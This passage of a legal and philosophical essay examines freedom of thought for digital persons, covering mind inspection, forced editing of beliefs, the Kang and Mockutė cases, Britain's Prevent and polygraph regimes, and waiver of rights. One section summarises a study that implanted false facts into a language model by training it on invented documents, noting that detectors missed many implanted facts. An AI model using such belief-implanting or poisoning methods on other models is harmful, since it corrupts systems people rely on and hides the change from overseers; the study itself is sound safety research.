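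Public code would not guarantee that trust. She would also need proof that the inspector in her memory was running the published code, and enough understanding of the code to know what it would do. Bostrom and Shulman recognise a similar problem with "treaty bots", AIs that would enforce agreements between rivals. If two parties build one together, the plan fails if either cannot detect a "Trojan horse" hidden in it by the other. An ordinary digital person would be in a weak position to check a state's inspector.

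Even a perfect inspector would read everything before forgetting it, so it would only keep private information from leaking. Bostrom and Shulman claim no more than that when they say such information would not reach "the outside world". Elsewhere they suggest that an AI might violate someone's privacy "merely by thinking" if it built a detailed model of their inner thoughts from their public behaviour. An inspector with full access would understand the chemist far better than an AI that had only watched her from outside. If understanding someone can violate their privacy before anything is disclosed, the inspector would still have violated the chemist's privacy, although forgetting would make the violation shorter.

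The German rules also treat intrusion and leakage as separate wrongs. Police must delete any core material they record, but promising to delete it does not permit them to record it. Horiuchi reaches a similar position by proposing separate duties for collecting the inputs, attributing a mental state to someone, and using that attribution. The duties on collection apply before the system has produced any result. Having the inspector forget what it found would help control what happens to the information later, but its search and its verdict would both still need justification.

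A defender of the inspector could fairly reply that no one's privacy suffers if a simple program only searches for exact copies of known files, just as few people feel that a spam filter has read their letters. But the chemist's design is new, so a program would have to understand her chemistry to recognise it. The better the inspector is at telling a weapon from a pesticide, the more its search resembles one mind reading another.

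Simple programs may also fail to stop when they should. In 2004 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) said that dignity may require a person to listen in, instead of leaving a recorder running, so that surveillance can end as soon as it reaches something intimate. The Court later clarified that automatic recording is not always unconstitutional. An intelligent inspector could stop at that point too, but only because it had understood what it was reading. If the inspector were a person, wiping its memory would also need its free consent.

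For the chemist, the most important limit is that the inspector is instructed to report criminal activity, and she has committed no crime. If the state may not punish thought, an honest inspector would read her complete design for a weapon that could kill a million people, report nothing and forget it. To catch her, the government would have to tell the inspector to report dangerous ideas as well as crimes, and somebody would have to list which ideas count as dangerous.

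## Changing a digital person's beliefs or values by force

If an inspector reported the chemist's design, the state would still have to decide what to do about her. It could guard ingredients and screen her messages for as long as she lived, or it could edit her, which might take an afternoon and make those precautions unnecessary.

The ICCPR's only express rule on changing minds is Article 18(2), which forbids "coercion which would impair" a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. It was written with threats and penalties in mind, but someone could edit a digital person's beliefs or values without using either.

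### Coercion, modification and manipulation

Human rights law has no single definition of coercion. Shaheed reports that national laws generally require force, or a threat that makes victims act against their will by putting them in immediate and reasonable fear. The drafting history suggests that Article 18(2) also covers some psychological influence, though not ordinary persuasion. Article 18(2) does not mention thought or conscience. Some scholars argue that it must still protect thought indirectly, because people arrive at beliefs by thinking, and the Human Rights Committee has already applied it to conscience.

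Coercion is one of three kinds of alteration that Shaheed thinks could violate freedom of thought. Another is modification, a direct change to someone's brain chemistry or function without their free and informed consent. It can happen without a threat or the victim's knowledge. Researchers have reportedly created artificial memories in mice, which the animals could recall much like genuine ones.

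The third kind, manipulation, works through a person's psychological processes instead of bypassing them. Shaheed suggests looking at whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, how unequal the two sides' power is, and whether anyone intended or caused harm. *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity* (Yildirim-Vranckaert, 2024) finds that the treaties formally cover manipulation, but that the right is too abstract and ambiguous to have had much practical effect.

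A state that threatened to switch the chemist off unless she renounced a belief would be coercing her. If it sent her forged news reports until she changed her mind, it would be manipulating her. Editing her beliefs or values directly would be closest to what Shaheed calls modification. He defines modification in terms of the brain, which she no longer has, but a court that accepted an emulated human as a person would have little reason to limit the definition to brains.

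### Thirteen years for refusing to convert

Yong-Joo Kang opposed South Korea's military government in the 1980s. He distributed pamphlets criticising it and made an illegal visit to North Korea. Security agents arrested him without a warrant in July 1985 and held him for 36 days. He said they tortured him during that time into confessing to espionage. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment, although he maintained that the "secrets" were public knowledge.

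The UN Human Rights Committee's *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003) deals mainly with what happened to Kang in prison. Officials classed him as a communist, a label he rejected, and placed him under the "ideology conversion system", which offered prisoners better treatment if they changed their political opinions. Parole officials had to examine whether a prisoner under this system had converted, and could ask for a written statement of conversion. Kang refused to convert and spent 13 years in solitary confinement. In 1992 he and 41 other prisoners challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, which dismissed their case because they had missed a 180-day deadline.

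In June 1998 South Korea replaced the system with an "oath of law-abidance". The government told the Committee that it only asked prisoners to promise to obey the law, and that 49 of them had gone free in a 1999 amnesty without taking the oath. Kang left prison in February 1999, but the authorities could still send him back.

The Committee could not examine the alleged torture or the original conviction, because both happened before South Korea accepted its complaints procedure in 1990. It found that the conversion system was coercive and that the oath was still coercive. Officials used privileges and the prospect of parole in a discriminatory way to change prisoners' political opinions. This violated Articles 18(1) and 19(1), each read with Article 26, which bans discrimination. The solitary confinement, apparently based only on Kang's presumed opinions, violated Article 10, which requires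 humane treatment of prisoners and makes rehabilitation the main aim of imprisonment. The Committee told South Korea to compensate him.

*Kang* is the one possible exception to Shaheed's finding that the Committee had never examined freedom of thought in a complaint. It helps the chemist, because the Committee condemned the offer of privileges as well as the solitary confinement. The Committee's reasoning helps less, because it said that South Korea had failed to justify the system as necessary for any permitted purpose, and described it as a restriction on expression and on manifesting belief. If the Committee had relied on the absolute protection of thought, no justification could have helped South Korea. Kang had also invoked Article 18(2), but the Committee made no separate finding on it.

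States have continued to run re-education programmes, including the camps reported in China's Xinjiang region. Shaheed notes that research does not clearly show whether such programmes change what people think.

### Psychiatric correction in Vilnius

Doctors can also pressure people to change their beliefs. The European Court of Human Rights' *Mockutė v. Lithuania* (2018) concerned Neringa Mockutė, a government lawyer who in February 2003 began attending a meditation centre run by the Osho religious movement. She had a breakdown that May, and an ambulance took her by force to a public psychiatric hospital in Vilnius, where she spent 52 days.

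Her doctors noted that she had an "uncritical attitude" to the centre and prescribed further "psycho-correction". By 20 June they recorded no psychotic symptoms, but complained in the same note that she was still "categorical" about attending the centre and had called it a personal matter. She later wrote that the doctors treated disagreement with them as a sign of illness and that this had delayed her release.

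Two Lithuanian courts agreed that the hospital had detained her unlawfully from the second day, since it never obtained the necessary court order. The Vilnius Regional Court also held that the hospital had violated her religious freedom by trying to alter her attitude, and noted that it had not shown her practice to be dangerous. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding, reasoning that nobody had forbidden her to perform religious rites and that trying to make her critical of her convictions did not breach her freedom. The Court of Appeal's reasoning gets the usual order of protection backwards, because a state may sometimes restrict rites but may never force someone to change their convictions.

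The European Court found a violation of Article 9, and another of Article 8 because the hospital had disclosed private information about her. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, attributes the Article 9 violation to the staff failing to respect her religion and restricting her practice. ECHRCaseLaw's *Psychiatric hospital infringed patient’s right to privacy* emphasises the hospital's effort to influence her beliefs. ECHRCaseLaw's description would make the case a better precedent for the chemist, who practises nothing that the state could restrict.

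### Why editing strains the text

Kang and Mockutė could both resist. Kang never converted, and Mockutė was still meditating at the same centre in 2015. Officials who edited the chemist would not need her to give in, so they would have no reason to threaten or reward her. A government could argue that this is not coercion, because coercion makes people act against their will and the edited chemist does what she wants.

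That argument works only if we look solely at her will after the edit. She refused the edit, and officials overrode her refusal by physically altering the machine she runs on, which is force in the ordinary sense. No act could impair the freedom to hold a belief more than removing it. If a court still did not consider this "coercion", it could treat the edit as modification under Article 18(1), which does not require a threat.

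Her later approval is harder to assess. People who have changed their minds usually prefer their new opinions, and we do not dismiss the gratitude of someone whose friend argued them out of a cruel belief. But that person heard the friend's reasons and could have rejected them. The chemist would approve because officials had given her the values she used to judge their actions. A prisoner successfully converted by South Korea might also have approved, but the Committee condemned the system without asking what its converts thought.

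*Forum internum revisited* (Stenlund and Slotte, 2018) considers the absolute core of freedom of belief in terms of negative liberty, authenticity and capability. Negative liberty means freedom from interference, so later approval could not excuse an edit. If authenticity means that a person's beliefs are her own, approval produced by the edit proves very little. Capability is a less reliable protection, because if only the chemist's ability to form and defend opinions counted, a state could replace her political views and try to justify the edit by showing that she argued well for the new ones.

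Enforcement is also difficult in practice because a victim who is satisfied with her new beliefs or values won't complain. Someone else would have to bring the case, perhaps an unedited fork or a lawyer she had instructed before the edit.

### An experiment in implanting beliefs

Researchers can already do a limited version of this to language models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible reports of recent events, while others were obviously false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

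The researchers compared three methods: instructing the model to accept the fact, making targeted changes to its internal parameters, and training it further on 40,000 invented documents in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it held to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal states resembled those for genuine knowledge.

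Instructions often changed the model's answers, but the change tended not to last when the model was challenged. The targeted edits performed poorly throughout. Training on invented documents worked much better. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested it indirectly, for example by asking for smart-oven code and bakery maintenance budgets. For most kinds of fact, the trained models kept to the falsehood even after the researchers told them that their training had been false and to rely on common sense. In four-turn debates, they often tried to persuade their opponent of it. With a second model, extra reasoning of up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) made almost no difference.

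Slocum and colleagues also trained detectors to pick out false facts from a smaller model's internal states. The detectors caught most of the false facts, but missed every implanted event dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. A lawyer might likewise be unable to prove which of an edited digital person's beliefs the state had implanted.

The method had limits. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers implanted isolated facts and did not test values or whole systems of belief, so the experiment does not show that anyone can cleanly replace a political outlook. But they found signs that the method works better in larger models.

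The experiment also shows how easily Shaheed's categories can overlap. Training the model on 40,000 false documents resembles manipulation, but it is closer to modification because it changed the model's parameters directly, and the model could not stop reading as a person given propaganda could.

### The psychiatric exception

Most legal systems allow doctors to sometimes change people's thoughts without consent. In Britain, for example, a patient may have to take antipsychotic medication for months to weaken delusional beliefs. Ligthart and colleagues point out that a broad and absolute freedom of thought would prohibit this. They think some compulsory treatment is justified, so a broad right would need exceptions. They also cite Mari Stenlund's observation that some patients experience psychosis as a foreign entity that has seized them, in which case treatment may restore their freedom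 of thought.

Bublitz has proposed an exception for interventions that meet seven conditions. The table shows how these conditions apply to an edit meant to protect the public from the chemist.

| Bublitz's condition | A security edit of the chemist |
|---|---|
| The person is not competent to decide about the intervention | Fails, since she can reason and understands the choice |
| It aims to relieve substantial deficits in thinking or rational belief formation | Fails, since knowing how to make a weapon is not a deficit |
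| It is in the person's best (medical) interest | Fails unless the design is making her ill |
| No less invasive means exists | Passes only if outside controls would not work |
| The benefits outweigh the setbacks | Might pass if benefits to the public count |
| It does not primarily pursue other governmental goals | Fails, since its main goal is public safety |
| It does not seek to imprint moral, political or other values | Depends on the edit |

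No edit made for security could satisfy the sixth condition, though an edit made for another purpose might still make the public safer. Suppose a copying fault left the chemist with the delusion that her neighbours were about to delete her, and she designed the weapon to stop them. Repairing the fault would be treatment, and it could meet all seven conditions. Officials would have to leave the design in place, but she might well abandon it herself once she understood that nobody was threatening her.

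Ligthart and colleagues note that Bublitz's exception is stricter than some present practice, because doctors sometimes treat competent people who refuse. Many laws allow compulsory treatment when a mental disorder makes someone dangerous to others. A government that wanted to edit the chemist would therefore have a strong incentive to call her wish a disorder. Mockutė's doctors, for example, recorded her loyalty to a meditation centre in her hospital notes as something to correct. A diagnosis would have to rest on a fault in how the chemist reasons, not merely on an alarming conclusion.

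### Deleting the design

The mildest of the four edits a state might consider is to delete only the weapon design. Article 18(2) offers little protection against this, because a design is not a religion or belief. On the broad reading of "thought", Article 18(1) would prohibit the deletion as modification without consent. On the moderate reading, the chemist would probably have to rely on her qualified rights to privacy and mental integrity. *Kang* and *Mockutė* would not help her much, since both cases concerned beliefs.

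The dignity argument is also weakest here, at least for a sealed design. If courts ever accepted the implied limitations proposed in *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought*, this edit would be an obvious candidate for one.

It may be hard to keep the deletion small, though. If the chemist spent three months on the design, she would notice the gap in her memory, and she might investigate it and work the design out again. Officials could prevent that by giving her false memories of a dull project, but that would implant beliefs about her own life, which is a much more serious interference than removing a file.

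### Deleting the skill

Officials might instead remove the knowledge and skill that let her design weapons. A skill is not a belief either, so Article 18(2) again fits badly. Article 18(1) fits better than it did for the design, at least if it protects mental capacities, as Bublitz reads it.

American courts have considered damage to such capacities. Shaheed cites one that called psychosurgery a "drastic means" of affecting behaviour, because it impairs memory, abstract reasoning and the capacity for new learning. In *Rennie v. Klein*, another court recognised a right to protect one's mental processes from government interference. The interference in these cases resembles this edit much more than a change of political opinion does, although the decisions do not interpret the ICCPR.

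The dignity argument is stronger here too, since the edit takes away some of her capacity to reason. A state that revokes the chemist's licence stops her from working as a chemist, but she can still think as one. If it removes her skill, she can no longer design the weapon, but she also can't invent antidotes or fertilisers. Officials could try to limit the loss by corrupting only a few dangerous facts. Slocum and colleagues note that other researchers have explored using their document method to corrupt knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. But a chemist who is confident and wrong about poisons could kill someone by accident.

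### Removing the wish to use the weapon

A third edit would leave the chemist's knowledge intact and remove only her wish to use it. This might protect the public better than deleting a design, which she could work out again if she still wanted to use it. If a wish counts as an opinion, as Bublitz thinks, Article 19(1) protects it. Article 18(2) would apply only if the wish formed part of a belief.

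South Korea's oath is the closest precedent. The government said it did not care what prisoners thought as long as they obeyed the law, and a state that removed the chemist's wish would probably say the same. The Committee rejected that defence because officials used the oath selectively to change political opinions. It did not decide whether a state could target a person's wish to break the law if it did so regardless of the person's politics.

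The dignity argument is clearer. The chemist has not decided whether to use the weapon, and a person who is deciding has to be able to consider both what she wants and the reasons against it. Officials who removed the wish would be making the decision for her. Mendlow's objection to forcibly removing wicked intentions also applies to wishes, with the same exception for public necessity.

She might also hate the wish and experience it as an intrusion, as some patients experience psychosis. That would be a good reason to offer her the edit but not to impose it, because a competent person who dislikes a temptation may still prefer to overcome it herself.

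### Changing the political belief behind the wish

Suppose the chemist wants to use the weapon because she believes that humanity ought to end, and the state replaces that belief with a more hopeful one. Article 18(2) plainly covers such a belief. If a state may not use parole to change a prisoner's politics (*Kang*), or psychiatric sessions to change a patient's religion (*Mockutė*), it can hardly be free to change a belief directly.

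A government could distinguish *Kang* by editing everyone who wanted to use such a weapon, whatever their politics. That might answer the charge of discrimination, but not the objection under Article 18 itself. The edit also fails the last of Bublitz's conditions, and it is the clearest example of a violation of dignity.

Changing the belief by force might not even remove the wish. Many people have thought that the world would be better without human beings and have harmed nobody, so the belief alone does not explain the wish. Officials might also have to change her views on suffering, duty and the value of future lives. The state may still argue with her about all of these, because the drafters chose not to ban persuasion.

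### Choosing a new person's first values

The rules on editing cannot apply in the same way to the creation of an AI. Whoever trains it has to give it some values or leave them to chance, and before it exists there is nobody whose beliefs the training could override or whose judgement it could bypass. Article 18(2) protects the freedom "to have or to adopt" a belief, which presupposes someone who can do so.

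A creator who gives an AI its values is partly comparable to a parent. Parents shape their children's values long before the children can object, and Article 18(4) respects their liberty to do so. But children can later reject what their parents taught them. If a creator made an AI permanently unable to reconsider its values, it would have no freedom to adopt others, and the wrong would continue for as long as the AI existed.

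Whether training creates a person or edits one depends on when the person begins to exist, not on the technique. Slocum and colleagues changed a finished model with a training method much like the one used to build such models. If an AI became a person halfway through training, the next round of the same training would alter a person's mind, and it may be impossible to tell when that change occurred. A cautious rule would treat an AI as a person once it could understand a proposed change and object to it.

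### Restoring an old backup

Backups make it harder to say what counts as changing a digital person's beliefs or values by force. Suppose officials have a copy of the chemist from January, before she thought of the weapon. In June they erase the running instance and start the January copy. They could say that they edited nothing, because every belief in the copy was once her own, and that they merely started a person whose values they did not choose.

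But the chemist who existed in June loses the design, the wish and everything else she had learned or come to believe since January. This edit only deletes, but it deletes much more than the design. The harm depends partly on the backup's age. Losing a day would resemble being unable to remember a night, while losing twenty years might be closer to death.

If officials started the January copy and left the June instance running, there would be two people, each with her own inner sphere, and neither would lose a belief. An instance that objected to a restoration could therefore point out that the state can bring back the earlier chemist without erasing the later one.

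Hardware failure is a harder case. If an accident destroys the June instance, no running person remains whose mind the state could alter, and someone must decide which backup to start. Choosing the most recent one follows a rule that ignores what she believed. If officials searched her backups for the last one with acceptable politics, they would be selecting her values as surely as if they had edited them. So the protection must apply even when no instance is running, and must cover how officials choose among the stored versions of a person who already has a history.

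Restoration might sometimes qualify as treatment, for example if a virus had destroyed her ability to reason and nobody could repair the damage. It may also fail as a security measure, because the January chemist has the same knowledge and curiosity that led her to the design the first time, and by June she may have designed the weapon again. Officials would then have to keep returning her to January, and she would never remember the earlier restorations.

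## Programmes that police dangerous thinking

Officials who kept returning the chemist to January would be acting against a danger before any crime had been committed. Several states already do this with human beings, though with cruder tools. British teachers report pupils who may be drifting towards terrorism, and British probation staff give released terrorist offenders lie-detector tests. In Xinjiang, from 2017, China detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim people, often for religious habits that officials took as signs of extremism. None of these governments can read minds, so officials infer what people think from what they say, do and wear, whom they know and how their bodies react.

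### How a Prevent referral works

Prevent is the part of Britain's counter-terrorism strategy that aims to stop people becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 requires schools, universities, health services, councils, prisons and the police to help. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), a teacher who notices worrying behaviour should discuss it with the school's safeguarding lead and, if still concerned, send a form to the police. Specialist officers assess how susceptible the person is to radicalisation and whether they might commit or support terrorism. The officers pass some cases to Channel, a local panel that can include council, police, education and health staff. Channel may offer mentoring, theological guidance, or help with education and careers.

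People make referrals to the police when they are worried about something a person has said, read or done. The person need not have broken any law, and a referral does not create a criminal record.

Henrys, in *Hundreds of children under 10 referred to Prevent*, reports 10,293 referrals about 9,957 people in the year to September 2025. That was 39% more than in the previous twelve months and the most since records began in 2015.

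| Type of concern | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No identified ideology | About 5,800 | 56% |
| Extreme right-wing | 2,103 | 20% |
| Islamist | 860 | 8% |
| Fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks | 818 | 8% |
| Several ideologies, none dominant | 353 | 3% |
| Incel | 95 | 1% |
| Left-wing | 32 | 0.3% |

For 79% of these referrals, officials either took no further action or sent the case to services outside Prevent, according to Rights & Security International's *More autistic people referred to Prevent, new Home Office statistics indicate*. Channel took on 18%, according to Bro Radio's *Record number of referrals to counter terror programme as cases surge*.

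A referral's chance of reaching Channel depends heavily on the type of concern. Figures for the year to March 2025 in the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) imply that Channel took on about 34% of extreme right-wing referrals, 26% of Islamist ones and only 7% of those with no clear ideology, by far the largest group. Of the cases Channel closed that year, 85% ended with no remaining concern about radicalisation. This is not a success rate, because panels adopt some cases only to find out whether there is a problem.

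### The dispute over whether Prevent works

Defenders of Prevent argue that the attacks it failed to stop show it should look at more people rather than fewer. Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*, reviewed the cases of two killers who had been in contact with the programme. One was Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. Prevent had received three referrals about him, and officials closed his case because he had no clear ideology.

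The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) gives defenders some support. The auditors found evidence that Channel helps the people it supports, and noted that the programme costs little compared with a terrorist attack. But they also found it "inherently difficult to prove" that Prevent reduces terrorism, and could not reach a normal conclusion on value for money. Prevent Watch's *National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective* (2026) emphasises this, but because terrorist attacks are so rare, failing to prove that Prevent reduces them is weak evidence that it doesn't.

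Critics have a stronger case about people referred to Prevent by mistake. Rights & Security International, a campaign group, counts 1,833 referrals of people with diagnosed or suspected autism, 18% of the total, and objects that these people now have long-lasting police records. Its literature review found no persuasive link between autism and violence. The Children's Commissioner found that 79% of the 4,715 referrals involving children in the year to March 2025 closed without progressing further in the programme. A report quoted in GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says* goes further and denies that radicalisation predicts who will become a terrorist.

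Defenders of the programme can cite the closure rate as evidence that police filter out weak referrals, and critics can cite it as evidence that thousands of people come under suspicion for nothing. Both are right. The Southport case shows why the problem is hard to fix, since a threshold low enough to keep Rudakubana in the programme would also keep many people who would never hurt anyone.

### The Butt case

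Salman Butt edits Islam21C, a website about Islamic beliefs, and used to speak often at universities. In September 2015 a government press release named him as an extremist "hate speaker". He denied it and challenged both the Prevent guidance for universities and the Home Office's collection of information about him.

Etherton, Sharp and Irwin (2019) heard Butt's appeal in *R (Butt) -v- SSHD*. The guidance defined extremism chiefly as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values", such as democracy and the rule of law. By that definition, someone who silently rejects democracy is not an extremist. The Home Office unit that researched Butt relied on talks and writings he had made public, so in his case the state was assessing speech.

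The judges observed that he wanted to spread his views but also complained that the state had recorded them. They concluded that he could not reasonably expect privacy for opinions he was still promoting. They distinguished his case from that of Catt, a protester whose presence at demonstrations police had logged in a database. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in January 2019 that keeping those records was unjustified.

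The Home Office won on four of the five grounds, including freedom of speech, according to its *Statement in response to Prevent Duty Guidance judgment* (2019). It lost on one paragraph of the guidance, which told universities to cancel an event unless they were "entirely convinced" that they could fully remove the risk of drawing people into terrorism. Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, explains that the guidance was not balanced and accurate enough to help universities weigh that risk against their duty to protect free speech.

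None of Butt's five grounds relied on Article 9 of the European Convention. That made sense because his complaint was about speech, but it means the leading judgment on Prevent does not cover freedom of thought. The privacy ruling would still help the chemist, because the court's reasoning against Butt depended on his having published his views, and she has told nobody about her design.

### Polygraph tests after prison

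Section 32 of the Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Act 2021, *Polygraph licence conditions for terrorist offenders* (2021), extended polygraph testing, which probation staff already used on sex offenders, to terrorist offenders. HMPPS, the prison and probation service for England and Wales, sets out the rules in *Polygraph Examinations* (2021), which it last revised in January 2026. The test applies to adults on licence (supervised release) after a sentence of at least 12 months for a terrorist or terrorist-connected offence. Staff must also have assessed them as posing a high or very high risk of harm.

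Sensors record the person's blood pressure, blood flow, breathing and sweat while they answer a few questions they have heard in advance. The examiner uses these reactions to judge whether the answers were truthful. A result that suggests deception normally leads to another test in about three months instead of about six.

Most questions are about conduct, because the main purpose is to check whether people are keeping to their other licence conditions. But probation staff can also suggest topics that worry them, including the person's "current attitude". Someone asked about their attitude has to say what they think while an examiner watches for signs of lying.

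No one can be sent back to prison for a bad result alone, but refusing to cooperate or trying to cheat the test breaches the licence. An admission at any point in the session can lead to recall if it shows another breach or a danger that staff can no longer manage. Prosecutors may not use what the person says against them in criminal proceedings, but staff may pass it to the police, who can look for other evidence.

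Officials probably gain more from what people say under pressure than from the polygraph readings. The UK government introduced the test for terrorist offenders without a pilot, citing two recent attacks and the test's results with sex offenders. A later government review drew on interviews with examiners and probation staff and a survey of people who had to take the test. According to HMPPS, the review found that the extra information helped staff manage risk. That suggests the tests are useful, but not that examiners can tell when someone is lying.

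HMPPS treats testing as a privacy matter and warns staff that testing anyone outside the legal criteria may breach Article 8. Asking about attitudes also raises an issue under the ban on forced disclosure, because the person can go to prison for refusing to take part. A government would answer that these people have already committed serious crimes and that the alternative to the test is often prison. That argument has some force for them, but it doesn't apply to the chemist, who has no conviction.

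### What UN reviewers objected to

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, examined programmes against "violent extremism" in a 2020 report to the Human Rights Council. She objected mainly to their vagueness. "Extremism" has no agreed meaning in binding international law, and she argued that if a state makes it a crime, people cannot know what the law forbids. She also criticised the lack of independent evidence that such programmes work, and worried about teachers, doctors and social workers having to report people who trust them.

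These programmes differ by country in what they measure and in their consequences, which range from an unwanted conversation to prison. Ní Aoláin relied on a wide range of rights, including expression, religion, privacy and association. She wanted states to respond to conduct and not to opinions alone, which comes close to defending the inner sphere. But she did not work out what absolute freedom of thought would require, which Shaheed took up a year later.

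Xinjiang shows how much harm a vague definition of extremism can do. According to the UN human rights office's August 2022 assessment, regional rules on "de-extremification" listed outward signs of extremism, including face veils, irregular beards and refusing radio and television. A leaked local list that the office considered gave further reasons for detention, such as applying for a passport or having too many children. Officials treated each of these as evidence of a dangerous belief and sent many of these people to what China called vocational training centres.

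The office interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been held or had worked in facilities in the region. China described the centres as a way to help people whose conduct was minor or not yet criminal. The office found that people could not leave, that the detention was arbitrary and discriminatory, and that it might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the assessment.

Its main conclusions concern liberty, torture, discrimination, religious identity and expression, privacy and movement. They do not rely on freedom of thought as a separate right, although political indoctrination was a central purpose of the centres. This may be partly because China had signed the ICCPR but not ratified it. The Human Rights Committee had found that South Korea's much smaller ideology conversion system breached Article 18(1).

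Reviewers also have a practical reason to rely on qualified rights, which let judges correct part of a programme and leave the rest in place. If the Court of Appeal had found that the Prevent guidance infringed an absolute right, it could not have objected to one paragraph for being badly balanced. As a result, reviewers have examined these programmes closely without settling whether a state may act against people because of what it believes they are thinking.

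### Signs in place of thoughts

A state that promised never to inspect digital persons would probably watch for outward signs of dangerous thinking instead. It might note who rents chemical databases, buys unusual amounts of computing power or suddenly encrypts their storage. All of this is conduct, so absolute freedom of thought does not forbid watching it.

Prevent's figures suggest how poor such signs can be. Referrals for a fascination with extreme violence fell from 286 in April to June 2025 to 183 in July to September (Rennolds, 2026, *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*). The Home Office suggested that the school holidays might explain the drop, in which case the number of referrals depends partly on how many teachers are watching.

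The high number of autistic people in these programmes is another warning. Observers may mistake an intense, narrow interest or an unusual way of talking for a threat. An AI that did not come from a human brain might seem strange to human assessors in almost everything it did, and a digital chemist would spend a lot of time on toxic compounds, whatever she meant to do with them.

The state's response to what it observes matters more than the surveillance itself. Cutting the chemist's computing power because her purchases suggest she has been thinking about weapons would punish her for a thought, even if officials were wrong about what she was thinking.

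### Consent with the police behind it

Channel support is voluntary and requires the person's consent, or a parent's if they are under 18. This matters greatly under Article 18 because a mentor who argues with a willing listener is using persuasion, which the treaty allows.

Refusing Channel does not necessarily end the matter, however. Counter-terrorism police then consider whether enough concern remains to manage the case themselves, and a person who knows this may accept a mentor they don't want. But in the year to March 2025, 616 people refused support and 767 accepted it in cases where the Home Office recorded the answer. That is a refusal rate of 45%, which suggests that the scheme is not compulsory in practice for many of the people offered it.

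One test of whether such an offer is voluntary is whether refusing it changes how the state treats the person. Refusing does them no harm if the police would have watched them anyway on the same evidence, but the offer is partly a threat if officials treat refusal as a further sign of danger. The threat is more open with the polygraph condition, because everyone involved knows that refusing can mean prison.

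The difference would be greater for digital persons, because the state could do more to those who refused. Suppose the chemist declined sessions with a mentor, and the police then delayed all her outgoing messages to inspect them. She would be free to refuse only in the sense that South Korea's prisoners were free to refuse conversion.

### Categories that grow

Prevent began by looking for people drawn towards terrorist ideologies, but the Home Office said in February 2026 that "a clear identifiable ideology is not mandatory" for a referral. Its *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026) confirms that policy. The department is also testing ways to detect early signs of risk on social media and other platforms, and is working with technology companies to find people who might look at illegal terrorist material and offer them support before they commit an offence.

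These changes were a response to a serious failure, as the narrower approach had missed Rudakubana. In April 2026, the UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee found that the referral system was unprepared for modern extremism. Polygraph testing expanded similarly, from sex offenders to terrorist offenders, after attacks at Fishmongers' Hall and in Streatham. A programme can therefore expand a long way without anyone acting in bad faith, because each attack reveals a kind of person the existing rules did not cover.

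Human programmes run short of staff. The National Audit Office found that the rise in referrals, and the growing share without a clear ideology, had increased workloads and sent more borderline cases to panels. It warned that different councils might decide similar cases differently. These are real failings, but the shortage also limits how far the programme can spread.

Officials could widen a mind scan just by changing the description of what it looks for, and the new version could run on every digital person the same day. It could also search memories formed years before the change. A scan that began with one nerve agent could soon cover every toxic compound, and later an interest in such compounds. Parliament could fix the list of targets by statute, but it would face pressure to extend it after the first attack that the scan missed.

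### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspection might avoid the main practical weakness of these programmes. Prevent staff infer an intention from a remark or a search history, whereas an inspector might read the intention itself. That would spare many people Prevent wrongly suspects and remove the critics' best evidence, that the signs predict so little. Anyone who opposed Prevent only because it makes mistakes might have to accept an accurate inspection.

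But an inspector can find only the thoughts a person already has. The Home Office thinks that many people who come to Prevent's attention have views that are not yet developed or fixed. The chemist has not decided whether to use her weapon, so even a perfect scan would find no intention, and she could form one the next day. To be sure that she had not, officials would have to keep reading her mind indefinitely.

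The other difference is that Prevent looks for people who might come to want violence, on the assumption that the means are easy to find, like the knife Rudakubana used. The chemist has already worked out the means but may never want to use them. Because her design is a capability rather than an ideology, some of the objections to these programmes are weaker in her case. A state that searched for it would not need to single out a religion or political movement, and a law could describe a particular weapon far more exactly than it could define extremism.

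It also makes the programmes' usual remedies much less useful. A mentor or theologian might persuade a young man to give up a violent cause, leaving little to fear from him. If the same mentor persuaded the chemist never to use her weapon, she would still remember how to make it, and a thief who copied her memory might be willing to use it.

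## Giving up freedom of thought as a condition of being created

A government that doubted whether a mentor could keep the chemist harmless might act before she existed, by letting companies start digital persons only if officials could inspect or edit them for as long as they run. If she later objected, officials would answer that she had given up her freedom of thought in exchange for her existence.

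The ICCPR has no general rule on whether people can give up the rights it protects. Most of the law on waiver comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which developed it in cases about subjects such as trials, schools and jobs.

### When a person may waive a right

In 1999, about half of all Roma pupils in the Czech city of Ostrava attended special schools for children with mental disabilities, compared with 1.8% of other pupils. Eighteen Roma pupils complained of discrimination, and the government answered that their parents had agreed to the placements. In *D.H. and Others v Czech Republic* (2007), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights said that a person's waiver of a right must be unequivocal and given with full knowledge of the facts and without constraint. In cases about fair trials, the Court also requires safeguards that match the importance of what the person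 is giving up.

The judges were not satisfied with the parents' consent. The parents had signed a pre-completed form with no information about the alternatives or how the curricula differed. They also faced a dilemma, because their children risked isolation and ostracism in the ordinary schools. The judges added that even perfect consent would not have mattered, because a waiver of the right not to suffer racial discrimination would run counter to "an important public interest".

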